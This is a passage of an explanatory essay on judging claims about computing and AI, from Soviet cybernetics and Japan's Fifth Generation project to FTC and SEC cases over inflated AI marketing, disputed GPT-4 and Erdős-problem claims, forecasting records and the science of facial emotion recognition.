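Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. In the Soviet Union it included most of what Americans were beginning to call artificial intelligence. Soviet newspapers denounced it in the early 1950s as a capitalist pseudo-science. Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), by the historian Slava Gerovitch, describes how the official line then reversed, with the Communist Party's new programme of 1961 singling out cybernetics as crucial to building communism. Researchers proposed to link every Soviet enterprise to a national computer network that would process economic information in real time and optimise the whole economy.

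CIA analysts took the proposal seriously and warned the Kennedy administration. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a special assistant to the president, predicted in a memo that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would bring "a tremendous advantage". By 1970, he wrote, self-teaching computers might be managing groups of Soviet industries. A special panel of experts studied the threat, at far less cost than a new generation of missiles.

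The CIA gave a more measured assessment of the research itself in a 1964 report, *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, which relied mainly on published Soviet papers. The agency judged that Soviet work on search, pattern recognition and machine learning compared favourably with American work. Soviet research on planning was at a very early stage, but the West had made little progress there either. The agency also called artificial intelligence a "far-out" field whose potential nobody could yet evaluate.

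Two years later the agency reported that the number of Soviet cybernetics institutes had roughly doubled in 1965 and that it had observed more than 100 new computer centres. The planned network might eventually connect several thousand centres, but the CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) described work on it as still at an early stage.

These judgments of the research may well have been fair. Published papers are good evidence of what scientists know, since foreign specialists can check the mathematics. But Schlesinger was forecasting a change in the economy, which depended on ministries that were unwilling to share their data or power.

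In the 1970s the Soviet government began to computerise economic management on a huge scale. Each ministry built its own system, which did not work with the others, and lower officials supplied figures that made themselves look good. The number of documents circulating through the economy each year rose from about 4 billion in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every citizen. According to Nautilus, a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron.

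Schlesinger had at least put a date on his forecast, so anyone could check it later. He feared that computerisation might already be transforming Soviet production by 1970, but in that year the Soviet government had yet to make its main effort to computerise.

### What Japan planned

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had a high reputation abroad for guiding Japan's postwar industrial growth. In October 1981, Japanese planners presented plans for a new kind of computer at a conference in Tokyo, and the project began the next year. Engineers sorted computers into generations by their parts, from vacuum tubes to denser and denser chips. The planners chose the name "Fifth Generation" because they wanted to go beyond the fourth and change how computers worked as well as what they were made of.

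The new machine would have many processors working at once, whereas a conventional computer carried out its instructions one after another. People would program it in a language based on logic. Given a list of who is whose parent and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it would work out who the grandparents were. Each step of that reasoning is called a logical inference.

*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account by Koichi Furukawa, a professor at Keio University. The Fifth Generation project's goal was a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second. Anyone with access to the finished machine could check whether it met that target.

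The project's wider aims were much harder to check. The planners wrote of "knowledge information processing", which might mean anything from a better database to a machine with common sense. Newspapers usually preferred the more exciting meaning. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) described a campaign to create a machine that would think, talk and respond to spoken commands.

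The same newspaper described the project as a multibillion-dollar effort comparable to the American moon landing. It cost about 54 billion yen over 11 years, one year more than planned. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts this to about $417 million and puts the staff at around 100 young engineers.

### How a research project became a threat

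The American most responsible for the alarm was Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, which are programs that use the knowledge of specialists such as chemists or doctors. He had advised the Japanese project's planners and praised the project in a keynote speech at the Tokyo conference. According to *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), he then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it.

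In 1983 Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck made the warning public in their book *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge would soon matter more to national wealth than raw materials. Japan had few raw materials, so it had to dominate computing and the new knowledge industry. If it succeeded, they warned, it would become the world's leading industrial power, and America would be left as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They wanted a large American project in response and called it essential to national defence.

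Much of this argument concerned what Japan needed, not whether its engineers could build machines with the required intelligence. Japan's success with cars and televisions was weak evidence that they could, because copying and improving a known product is a different task from making a scientific discovery.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had little doubt that the Japanese would build the Fifth Generation's parallel machines. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1984), written for *Reason* magazine, he called this a "straightforward engineering task". He was much less hopeful about the intelligent use of knowledge. Common sense, for example, would require fundamental discoveries, which nobody can schedule.

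McCarthy had visited the project's institute, ICOT, and asked who was working on common sense. He was told that no one was. ICOT then had about 40 researchers, all under 35 and on three-year loans from computer companies, and McCarthy doubted that this arrangement suited such a problem. Common sense was his speciality, so he may have been inclined to think it important. But his question had a factual answer, and the project's staff had no obvious reason to understate their work.

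McCarthy also disagreed about the remedy. In a 1983 draft of the review, he argued that America should not copy the Apollo moon programme, because Apollo's managers could plan the whole project in advance and cut everything else, while nobody knew which research in artificial intelligence would turn out to matter. He preferred to fund good proposals from individual researchers, and he welcomed research paid for by industry.

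Another critic, Joseph Weizenbaum, compared the Japanese aims with older American promises. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written in 1958 that machines able to think, learn and create already existed, and that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Weizenbaum remarked that, if they were right, the Japanese were aiming at something Americans had nearly achieved 25 years before. His argument was about how often such claims had proved right, and it counted against Feigenbaum's hopes as much as Japan's.

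### The programmes abroad

The warnings had an effect within months. Thirteen American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included self-driving tanks.

In Britain, a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom proposed a national programme. Introducing the government's response in Parliament in April 1983, a minister cited the industry's concern about the "increasing threat of overseas competition" (Hansard (1983)). The government contributed £200 million and industry £150 million, according to Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986). By July 1985 officials had allocated £133 million of the public money to 192 projects, a minister told Parliament (Hansard (1985)). The programme was at odds with the government's stated belief in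 leaving the market alone, and Keliher (1987) set out to explain why in *Policy-making in information technology*.

The European Community created an even larger programme, ESPRIT. Garvey says that the size of DARPA's budget inspired it, while the *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, a 1992 evaluation, traces it to the impression the Tokyo conference made on visiting government delegations. Both may be right, if the conference gave officials the idea and the size of the American budget helped them get funding for it.

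| Programme | Budget | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | about $417 million | 11 years |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | about $1 billion | 10 years |
| Alvey (Britain) | £350 million, or about $500 million | 5 years |
| ESPRIT (Europe) | $1.5 billion | 5 years |

The three foreign programmes together had about $3 billion, excluding MCC. This was about seven times what Japan spent, though the ratio is imprecise because exchange rates moved a great deal in the 1980s. Governments would have spent some of the money without Japan, since the Pentagon wanted intelligent weapons for its own reasons and British and European companies were already worried about American competitors. Still, several scientists who evaluated the Japanese project in 1992 named it as a cause of the foreign ones. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called them a "direct consequence".

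### The verdict of 1992

In October 1989, the project's leaders brought a machine to Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois to show American scientists. It was about the size of two refrigerators, had 16 processors and did not talk. The leaders said they also had a version with 64 processors, but it was too heavy to bring. They acknowledged they had not made the advances in artificial intelligence they had first expected. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's director, now described parallel processing and the related programming as the main goal.

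One industry analyst told the Los Angeles Times that 64 processors was quite a step down from 1,000. Ewing Lusk, who ran computing research at Argonne, thought the project was on track because this was only one stage. The openness of the Japanese also impressed him, and he said all their results were in the research journals.

In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the Fifth Generation project was ending without meeting many of its goals or producing technology that Japanese companies wanted (reprinted in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The computer industry had moved in another direction during the project's ten years, and MITI was offering to give the software away to anyone, including foreigners. Fuchi complained that critics had first called the project reckless and now blamed it for missing "such grand goals".

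Rick Stevens, an Argonne scientist who had worked with ICOT, gave a more detailed assessment. In Stevens (1992), in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, the claim is divided into separate questions:

| Question | Stevens's answer |
|---|---|
| Can logic programming support a whole, useful computing system? | Yes |
| Is the system so much easier that people will switch at once? | No |
| Does special hardware run knowledge-based programs faster than ordinary hardware? | No |
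| Will the world adopt such systems as a major alternative? | Probably not |
| Will they open up applications as important as those of early numerical computing? | Too early to tell |
| Did the project raise Japan's standing in computer science? | Absolutely yes |

The third answer is probably the most damaging, because the project had spent years designing special hardware. In its *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, ICOT described its final system as the fastest symbol-processing machine. Even if it was, few customers would buy a special machine when ordinary ones could do the job and were improving every year.

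Other evaluators rated the science more favorably. David Warren, a computer scientist at Bristol, said the project had a major scientific impact and gave a "tremendous boost" to research in logic programming. But he also said that the original plan was fuzzy, that some of its aims were grandiose, and that fixed stages and hardware deadlines had made it hard to change course (Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*). Bibel judged that the economic impact so far was close to zero, though he expected it to grow.

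ICOT had invited these foreign scientists, many of whom had cooperated with the project for years. The *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* thanks them for their encouragement. These ties are a reason to discount their praise somewhat. Their criticisms are more persuasive, since they had little to gain by disappointing their hosts.

### Whether "failure" is the right word

Garvey argues that American experts created the threat and that it was unfair to later call the Fifth Generation project a failure. The project had no plans for commercial products, so it could hardly have been meant to take over the world economy. DARPA had cut its support for artificial intelligence in the 1970s, after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. On Garvey's account, Feigenbaum saw that fear of Japan might bring back funding that researchers could no longer win with promises.

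Garvey's evidence on motive, which includes an interview Feigenbaum gave much later, doesn't rule out that he sincerely believed the warning. People often find a danger more convincing when their own field offers the remedy. The part of the argument about Japan's aims is easier to check. Furukawa's account in Kahaner's document confirms that MITI's planners wanted to move from catching up with foreign industry to making an international scientific contribution. Furukawa wrote it after the project had ended, when it was convenient to stress science over sales, but the open publication of results throughout the 1980s supports it.

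Commentators also applied the word "failure" almost entirely to Japan. According to Garvey, American commentators did not judge MCC, Strategic Computing, Alvey or ESPRIT by the same standard. One person at a Strategic Computing conference said that programme was already a success because "We've got the money." In a later article, Garvey calls the Japanese project the first large national effort in artificial intelligence free of military influence and the profit motive, which makes commercial success a strange test for it.

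Garvey is right that Japan never came close to what Feigenbaum and McCorduck feared, and that it had not announced any such plan. But the project did have broad aims in artificial intelligence, and its leaders admitted in 1989 that they had fallen short of them. It is fair to say the project failed in those aims, but "failure" poorly describes a research programme that built working parallel machines, trained hundreds of engineers and found that special hardware for logic wasn't worth having. That last finding was a negative result, which, as Stevens points out, is not a failure in basic research.

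Bibel thought the same people had overreacted twice, first in fear and then in scorn. Both times, they judged the project by a promise they had mostly invented.

### What a list of famous cases can show

The share of these announcements that proved true would be a misleading prior, because famous cases are not a random sample. Suppose a government makes 1,000 announcements, of which 700 are true. Historians might remember 20 of the false ones, because an exposed bluff makes a good story, and only 5 of the true ones. Four-fifths of the famous cases would then be false, though only 30 percent of all the announcements were.

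The record also has errors in the other direction, because a bluff that nobody exposes either drops out or counts as true. Claims that no outsider could ever test, such as the one about the Hefei device, tend not to become cases, so a list of settled cases makes checking look easier than it usually is. To estimate how often an institution's announcements are true, someone would have to write down every announcement it made in a given year, before knowing the results, and score them all later.

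The cases are more useful as evidence about checking claims. How long that took depended heavily on what was claimed. The 1957 missile test was an event at a known place, and an aircraft flew over the site within two days. Khrushchev's missile force supposedly existed already, but nobody knew where, so disproving the claim took about two and a half years and photographs of much of a continent. The Fifth Generation was a ten-year plan and took about that long to judge, but McCarthy had most of the answer eight years early, after visiting the institute and asking who was working on the hardest part.

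## The record of company announcements

Companies leave a fuller record than state laboratories because their customers and investors can complain, and a complaint can bring internal messages and awkward test results into a court file. Outsiders can then see how a claim went wrong, which they have never been able to do with the Hefei device. The claims below failed in four ways. Some sellers had no test that fitted the claim, one allegedly had people secretly doing the machine's work, one compared a real score with those of the wrong group of people, and one misdescribed what its system had done.

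### Accuracy that the seller had not tested

Workado, an Arizona company, advertised on its website that its tool for telling whether a person or a chatbot had written a text was 98.3 percent accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, investigated the figure. According to the FTC's *Complaint* of August 2025, the figure came from work by undergraduates in Norway.

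The students had built a model for their thesis to detect machine-written academic text and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado used the model unchanged and never tested it on the marketing copy its customers typically submitted, though it told them that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

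The 98.3 percent was a real result, but only for academic writing. The students had also published results for other kinds of writing. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and machine text from outside academia was 74.5 percent. On such text, the model recognised only 53.2 percent of the machine-written pieces.

Those last two figures measure different things. Suppose both describe the same test of 1,000 texts, half of them machine-written. The detector would catch 266 of the 500 machine-written texts. To get 745 answers right in all, it would also have to classify 479 of the 500 human texts correctly, wrongly flagging only 21. A coin toss would catch nearly as many machine-written texts, about 250, but it would also wrongly flag about 250 human texts.

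The FTC's own publicity left out this distinction. In April 2025 the FTC announced that the tool's "accuracy rate" on general text was just 53 percent, and one of its directors said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The complaint more carefully limits the comparison to a customer who submits only machine-written text. The agency had a good case without the stronger claim, but its press office exaggerated in much the same way as the British universities' press offices did.

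Workado settled with the FTC. Under the final order, it may advertise the accuracy of its detectors only if it already has reliable evidence for the claim.

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through security scanners, which more than 800 American schools have used. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had claimed its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless things like keys and laptops. No scanner is likely to do both, because making it sensitive enough to catch more knives also causes more false alarms from items like ring binders.

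In October 2022, a scanner at one school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. The FTC's announcement doesn't define this rate. It probably means that about half of the people walking through set off the alarm for no reason, so a school of 1,000 pupils would have to search about 500 bags every morning. If it meant that half of all alarms were false, the scanner would be very accurate, because hardly any pupils carry weapons.

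Evolv released a more sensitive setting for its scanners in 2023. It told customers that the scanners would still miss some knives, that false alarms would increase and that they might need more staff. This described the product much more accurately than the advertising had. Evolv had good reason to be frank with customers, who would soon discover these problems when they used the scanners.

The digital-rights group EFF quotes a passage of the complaint alleging that the scanners detect only metal, which means they differ from metal detectors largely in their marketing. PYMNTS's *FTC* reports Evolv's defence that the agency had not challenged the basic effectiveness of its technology. This is partly fair, since the settlement leaves the scanners on sale, but it also restricts what Evolv may claim and lets some schools cancel their contracts.

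Other companies have had even less evidence for their numbers. Kubient, an advertising-technology firm, told investors that its AI prevented about 300 percent more advertising fraud than competing products. US regulators alleged that the software had analysed no actual data. The former chief executive pleaded guilty and got a year and a day in prison, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

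### People doing the machine's work

Nate, a New York start-up, promised that its shopping app could buy things from any online shop with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that artificial intelligence completed the purchases. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment, brought a civil case. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, so the details that follow are allegations.

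According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an employee of an investment fund asked in early 2020 how often a human had to get involved. Saniger replied that the automation succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time, and over 99 percent of the time for the customers and sites Nate was targeting. But contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, were placing virtually all the orders by hand. In June 2021, as Nate was completing a funding round of about $34 million, an employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

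Before investing, the fund had an employee try the app by buying something from an online shop, and the purchase went through. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. They also had a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could promptly complete any later orders from those people.

The shoes arrive whether a program or a person fills in the form, so a successful purchase was almost no evidence of automation (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and repeating the test would not have helped. Saniger had also said that an average order took only ten seconds. That claim was easier to test because people need much longer. Placing a few hundred orders at once from unfamiliar addresses would probably have revealed that people were filling in the forms.

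Nate tracked the share of orders that its software completed, which investors needed to know, on an internal dashboard. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Saniger restricted access to the dashboard and justified this by calling the data a trade secret. But that share would tell a competitor very little about how the software works.

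In the autumn of 2021, Nate began to automate some of the work with bots, simple programs that can handle only the websites they have been set up for. Saniger had dismissed bots in his pitch to investors because they crash whenever a shop changes its pages.

In June 2022, a news article questioned Nate's use of AI. The company then failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023. It had sold more than $42 million of stock, according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), and the investors lost nearly all of that money.

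MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported the plea that December. As of June 2026, both cases were still at an early stage. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September, and the court had scheduled a status conference for November 5. Quinn Emanuel calls it the first case over AI claims to head to trial rather than settle. Companies in the earlier cases usually settled without admitting or denying anything, so American courts have said little about how much exaggeration the law allows.

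The method is older than AI. The same review describes a promotional video in which a prototype truck from the vehicle maker Nikola seemed to drive along a road. Regulators alleged that it was rolling downhill.

### A correct score and the wrong comparison

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, with a score in the top 10 percent of test-takers. The case shows how a company can make a misleading claim from a correct score.

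GPT-4 scored about 298 out of 400 on the bar exam. The body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report gave no source for the percentile it reported. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that this percentile fits a chart for the Illinois exam of February 2019. People who fail in July often try again in February, and repeat takers score much lower than first-time takers. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 people who took the exam in Illinois were repeating it.

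Martínez worked out where the same score would fall in other groups. The table gives the percentage of each group that GPT-4 beat.

| Group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July test-takers | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time test-takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The last row follows from the one above it. Of every 100 first-time takers, about 31 score below 270, the most common pass mark, and about 62 score below GPT-4. That leaves 69 people who passed, and GPT-4 beat 31 of them, or 45 percent. (The paper's abstract has 48 percent, which is the figure for a score of 300.)

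Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice part of the exam. GPT-4 got 75.6 percent of the questions right, almost exactly the 75.7 percent that the original researchers had reported. Its score varied with the wording of the instructions. It got 70.9 percent with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5 percent with worked examples and careful formatting, scores that correspond to the 70th and 95th percentiles among July test-takers.

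GPT-4's essay score is less certain. Official graders train for the job, use a detailed marking guide and practise on the same 30 essays until their marks agree. The researchers who graded GPT-4's essays were lawyers, but they reported no such training or guide. They compared the essays with sample answers from Maryland that had no published marks, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's.

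The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Much of the dispute is about whom to compare GPT-4 with, and that depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone deciding whether to let the model do legal work would want to compare it with people who had qualified as lawyers, and would also consider that legal work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions. For that reader, "top 10 percent" was badly wrong, and OpenAI had made things worse by calling its percentile estimates conservative.

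### Old solutions announced as new

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, some famous and others almost forgotten. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved. "Open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

In the autumn of 2025 a mathematician named Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the open problems and learned that somebody had already solved it. Scientific American reported that Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who was working at OpenAI, then searched for more such solutions. They found existing solutions to ten problems and partial solutions to eleven others.

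Sellke's post about this described the ten problems as "listed as open", which was accurate. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which made a good literature search sound like a mathematical breakthrough. Both posts appear in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder quotes him as saying "misinterpretation" instead, which is less critical of OpenAI. The researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake. The correction took only days because Bloom, who knew what "open" meant, was reading the same social media site.

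GPT-5's actual work was useful. OpenAI's later account, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), plainly describes it as a literature search and explains why such searches are hard. One problem came from a 100-page paper that listed many others and had roughly 700 citations. The problem's number on Bloom's website didn't help because the numbering began only in 2024. A mathematician would have needed to follow long chains of references or guess the right search phrase, whereas GPT-5 could work from the statement of the problem.

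### What sellers of emotion recognition gave up

Some companies have withdrawn a claim without a court order. HireVue, an American firm that runs video interviews for employers, used to analyse applicants' faces with software as part of its scoring. In November 2019 a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, complained about this to the FTC. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis, though it continued to score what applicants said. It said that for most jobs the visual data had far less connection with performance than other parts of the assessment, and that its software for analysing applicants' words had improved.

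In June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering new customers the face-analysis feature that it said could infer emotional states, and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. Natasha Crampton, who led the company's responsible AI work, cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and doubts about whether such inferences hold across different people, places and uses. Microsoft also withdrew the tools that guessed gender and age, so it had concerns beyond accuracy. It kept some of these functions for an app that describes the world to blind people.

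A company that withdraws a product it could still sell provides better evidence than one that praises it. But neither HireVue's withdrawal nor Microsoft's was very expensive. HireVue said that analyzing faces had added little, and Microsoft lost a minor feature of one service. Amazon kept selling emotion labels at the time. A buyer would mostly want such labels to show what a person feels, but Amazon's manual warned that they describe only how the face looks.

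Other companies still sell emotion recognition. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned it in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses, but companies may still sell it there for other purposes, such as market research. In China, equipment firms were showing police their supposed motive-reading cameras in 2026. The companies that withdrew early had large reputations to protect, so the remaining sellers may on average have less to lose from a false claim.

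### Doubts that proved wrong

The Erdős episode embarrassed OpenAI, and some commentators drew a wider conclusion from it. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the company's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao thought that AI's most immediate value in mathematics was in speeding up tedious tasks such as literature searches. This was a reasonable description of the tools available that October.

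The next claim was also mistaken. On Christmas morning, an undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, posted what looked like the first solution to an Erdős problem by an AI working alone. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. But on January 4, 2026, Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve another problem, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes both episodes.

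On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled a much more important Erdős question, the unit distance problem of 1946. The problem is to determine how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had generally believed Erdős's conjecture about the answer, but the model found a counterexample. Tim Gowers, a leading mathematician, wrote that if a human had written a paper with this result, it would have deserved a place in one of the field's best journals "without any hesitation".

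Seven months earlier, readers of Weil's post had to judge both whether GPT-5 had solved ten open problems and whether some AI would solve such problems soon. After Bloom's reply, the probability that GPT-5 had solved them was close to zero. But the failed announcement was hardly evidence about whether an AI would do so soon, since it revealed more about how OpenAI's managers wrote posts than about how fast its models were improving. Readers who lowered their estimate of that as well were mistaken.

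Professional forecasters have made larger errors in the same direction. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several tests by June 2022. The forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7 percent on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and the actual best was 50.3 percent. But on a test of how well image recognition withstands deliberate interference, progress was slower than they had predicted.

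In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants estimated the chance that AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters' estimate was 2.3 percent, and the experts' was 8.6 percent.

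In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced scores at the gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The contest's graders marked Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. Both companies published their solutions, so other mathematicians could check them.

This result favours the experts over the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four to one, though both groups had thought it unlikely. A single surprise could be bad luck, but when the institute compared forecasts with outcomes in 2025, it found the same pattern on three other AI tests. Across all four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and the experts 24.6 percent. The four misses were not independent, because all of them depended on how fast language models improved, and three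 involved either mathematics or general knowledge that the same models were learning. Still, the participants had expected some climate technologies to become cheap faster than they did, so general pessimism about technology can't explain the misses on AI.

Experts have also had trouble keeping up in 2026. Early in the year, Tao suggested that even moderately difficult Erdős problems might remain out of reach, according to The Decoder. The unit distance result came within months. Tao had good evidence, though, because only 1 to 2 percent of the AI attempts in a database of Erdős problems had succeeded, mostly on easier problems, and he warned that people rarely publish the failures.

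Larger counts from 2026 look similar. In January a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. It had solved four and found existing solutions to nine more, so most of the successes still came from searching the literature. In May another team at the company reported solving 9 of 353, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a harder test from that September. Bloom chose 68 open problems that seemed important and difficult, and Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. With more attempts and a larger budget, Astra solved three more. Bloom estimated that AI had solved perhaps three to five problems of this quality before the test.

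A low success rate is thus compatible with very fast progress. A model that solves 3 percent of a list of problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades will fail on almost every attempt, but it will still have done something most forecasters did not expect so soon.

### What the sound claims had in common

OpenAI's Erdős claims of October 2025 and May 2026 are easy to compare because the company and the subject were the same. An executive made the October claim in a post, while in May the company published an 18-page proof and a paper in which nine mathematicians discussed whether the proof was correct and why it mattered. Outsiders had no access to the model that produced the proof, but they could still check every line. A later project rewrote the proof in 1.2 million lines of code that a computer can check.

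Outsiders could not check how OpenAI had obtained the result. Epoch AI point out that AI companies have disclosed little about which problems they tried, how many times and at what cost. A proof found after 10,000 attempts is as valid as one found on the first, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model will do next time. In Epoch AI's own extra runs, Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in one of three. Publishing a single success on each would have made the two problems look equally easy.

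Honest claims in mathematics are unusually easy to support, because a proof can be checked on its own. Claims about most products need a test that resembles how the product will be used. Workado's number came from a sound test of academic abstracts, and GPT-4's score held up when Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part. Readers could have found the problems with both claims by asking exactly what each company had tested and what comparison it had made. Nate's investors had a harder task, because the claim was about how purchases were made and they could see only the finished purchase.

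A company's prestige was a poor guide to whether its claims would hold up, and so was the boldness of the claims. OpenAI made two of the misleading claims described here and also one of the most impressive true ones. The claim that an AI had overturned a conjecture from 1946 held up, though it was far bolder than the claim that a company's software could recognise chatbot prose, which did not.

Like the famous state announcements, these cases can't show how often such claims are false. The FTC issues a complaint when it has reason to believe that a company has broken the law, so its cases leave out companies whose detectors work as advertised.

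Regulators are also more likely to act against claims that someone can disprove. The FTC could challenge Workado's figure because the Norwegian students had published a more relevant one, and a stabbing drew attention to what Evolv's scanner had missed. A company whose software scores enthusiasm or loyalty may go years without a complaint, even if its scores are meaningless.

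## What a face reveals about emotion

Software that scores enthusiasm or anger from a face uses camera footage to work out which muscles have moved, then attaches a label such as "happy". The buyer then concludes that the person feels happy. In one of the Hangzhou classrooms, the program might report joy when the corners of a pupil's mouth rise, and the teacher might decide that the pupil was enjoying the lesson when the pupil was thinking about something else. The evidence is fairly good for the early steps and much weaker for the last, the conclusion about what the person feels, which is the one buyers usually care about.

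### From the camera to the muscles

Psychologists describe facial movements with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides the movements into numbered action units, each produced by one muscle or a small group of muscles. Action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, action unit 6 raises the cheeks, and action unit 4 lowers the brow. A broad smile that wrinkles the skin around the eyes is coded as 6 + 12. FACS has no codes for emotions, so two coders can record the same smile but disagree about what it means.

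Coding facial movements by hand takes 30 to 45 minutes for five seconds of video, according to Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) in *More than just smiling*. They used a commercial program, FaceReader 9, to code clips of 163 Dutch speakers recalling times when they had felt various positive emotions. A certified coder then checked 264 of the clips by hand. FaceReader scored 25 action units, but the researchers could use only 10, because its scores for the rest didn't agree well enough with the coder's.

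Smiles, raised cheeks and raised eyebrows passed this check. The lowered brow of a scowl is not among the ten, but people were recalling pleasant events, so the software probably had few scowls to detect. There was only one human coder, so some of the errors may also have been the coder's. But another team, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), also found that automatic tools kept getting certain action units wrong, so they coded the 604 photographs in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* by hand.

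A buyer can reasonably trust facial analysis software to detect an obvious smile in good light, but should ask for evidence that it can detect anything subtler. Newer software will probably fix many of the errors with subtle facial movements, since a trained person can see them.

### From a movement to an emotion word

Ekman is also the best-known defender of basic-emotion theory. In its classic form, the theory holds that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a typical facial configuration, or prototype, which people everywhere produce and recognise. The prototype for anger has lowered brows, wide eyes and tight lips. Supporters think each prototype is common and distinctive enough to reveal the emotion, but they allow exceptions. They explain a furious employee's smile, for example, by display rules, the social norms about who may show which emotion to whom.

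Other psychologists think the variation is part of how emotion works. On their view, an angry person scowls, laughs or keeps a blank face depending on what would help in the situation.

Much commercial software is built on the six prototypes. Before Microsoft withdrew its emotion feature, it described the emotions on its list as "cross-culturally and universally communicated". *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a critical review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), quotes this phrase and traces the prototypes to Charles Darwin. Darwin, inspired by an anatomist's drawings and a neurologist's photographs, stipulated which face went with which emotion. That doesn't make the theory wrong, but many later experiments made agreement easy by asking people to match posed versions of these faces to a short list of emotion words.

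Researchers who use more open methods in small, remote societies have found less agreement. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study of semi-nomadic people in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in a face.

The same observer may also label a face differently after learning more. *Context Reconsidered* reproduces a close-up of a woman's face that takes on a different meaning in the full photograph, which shows the tennis player Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister at the 2008 US Open.

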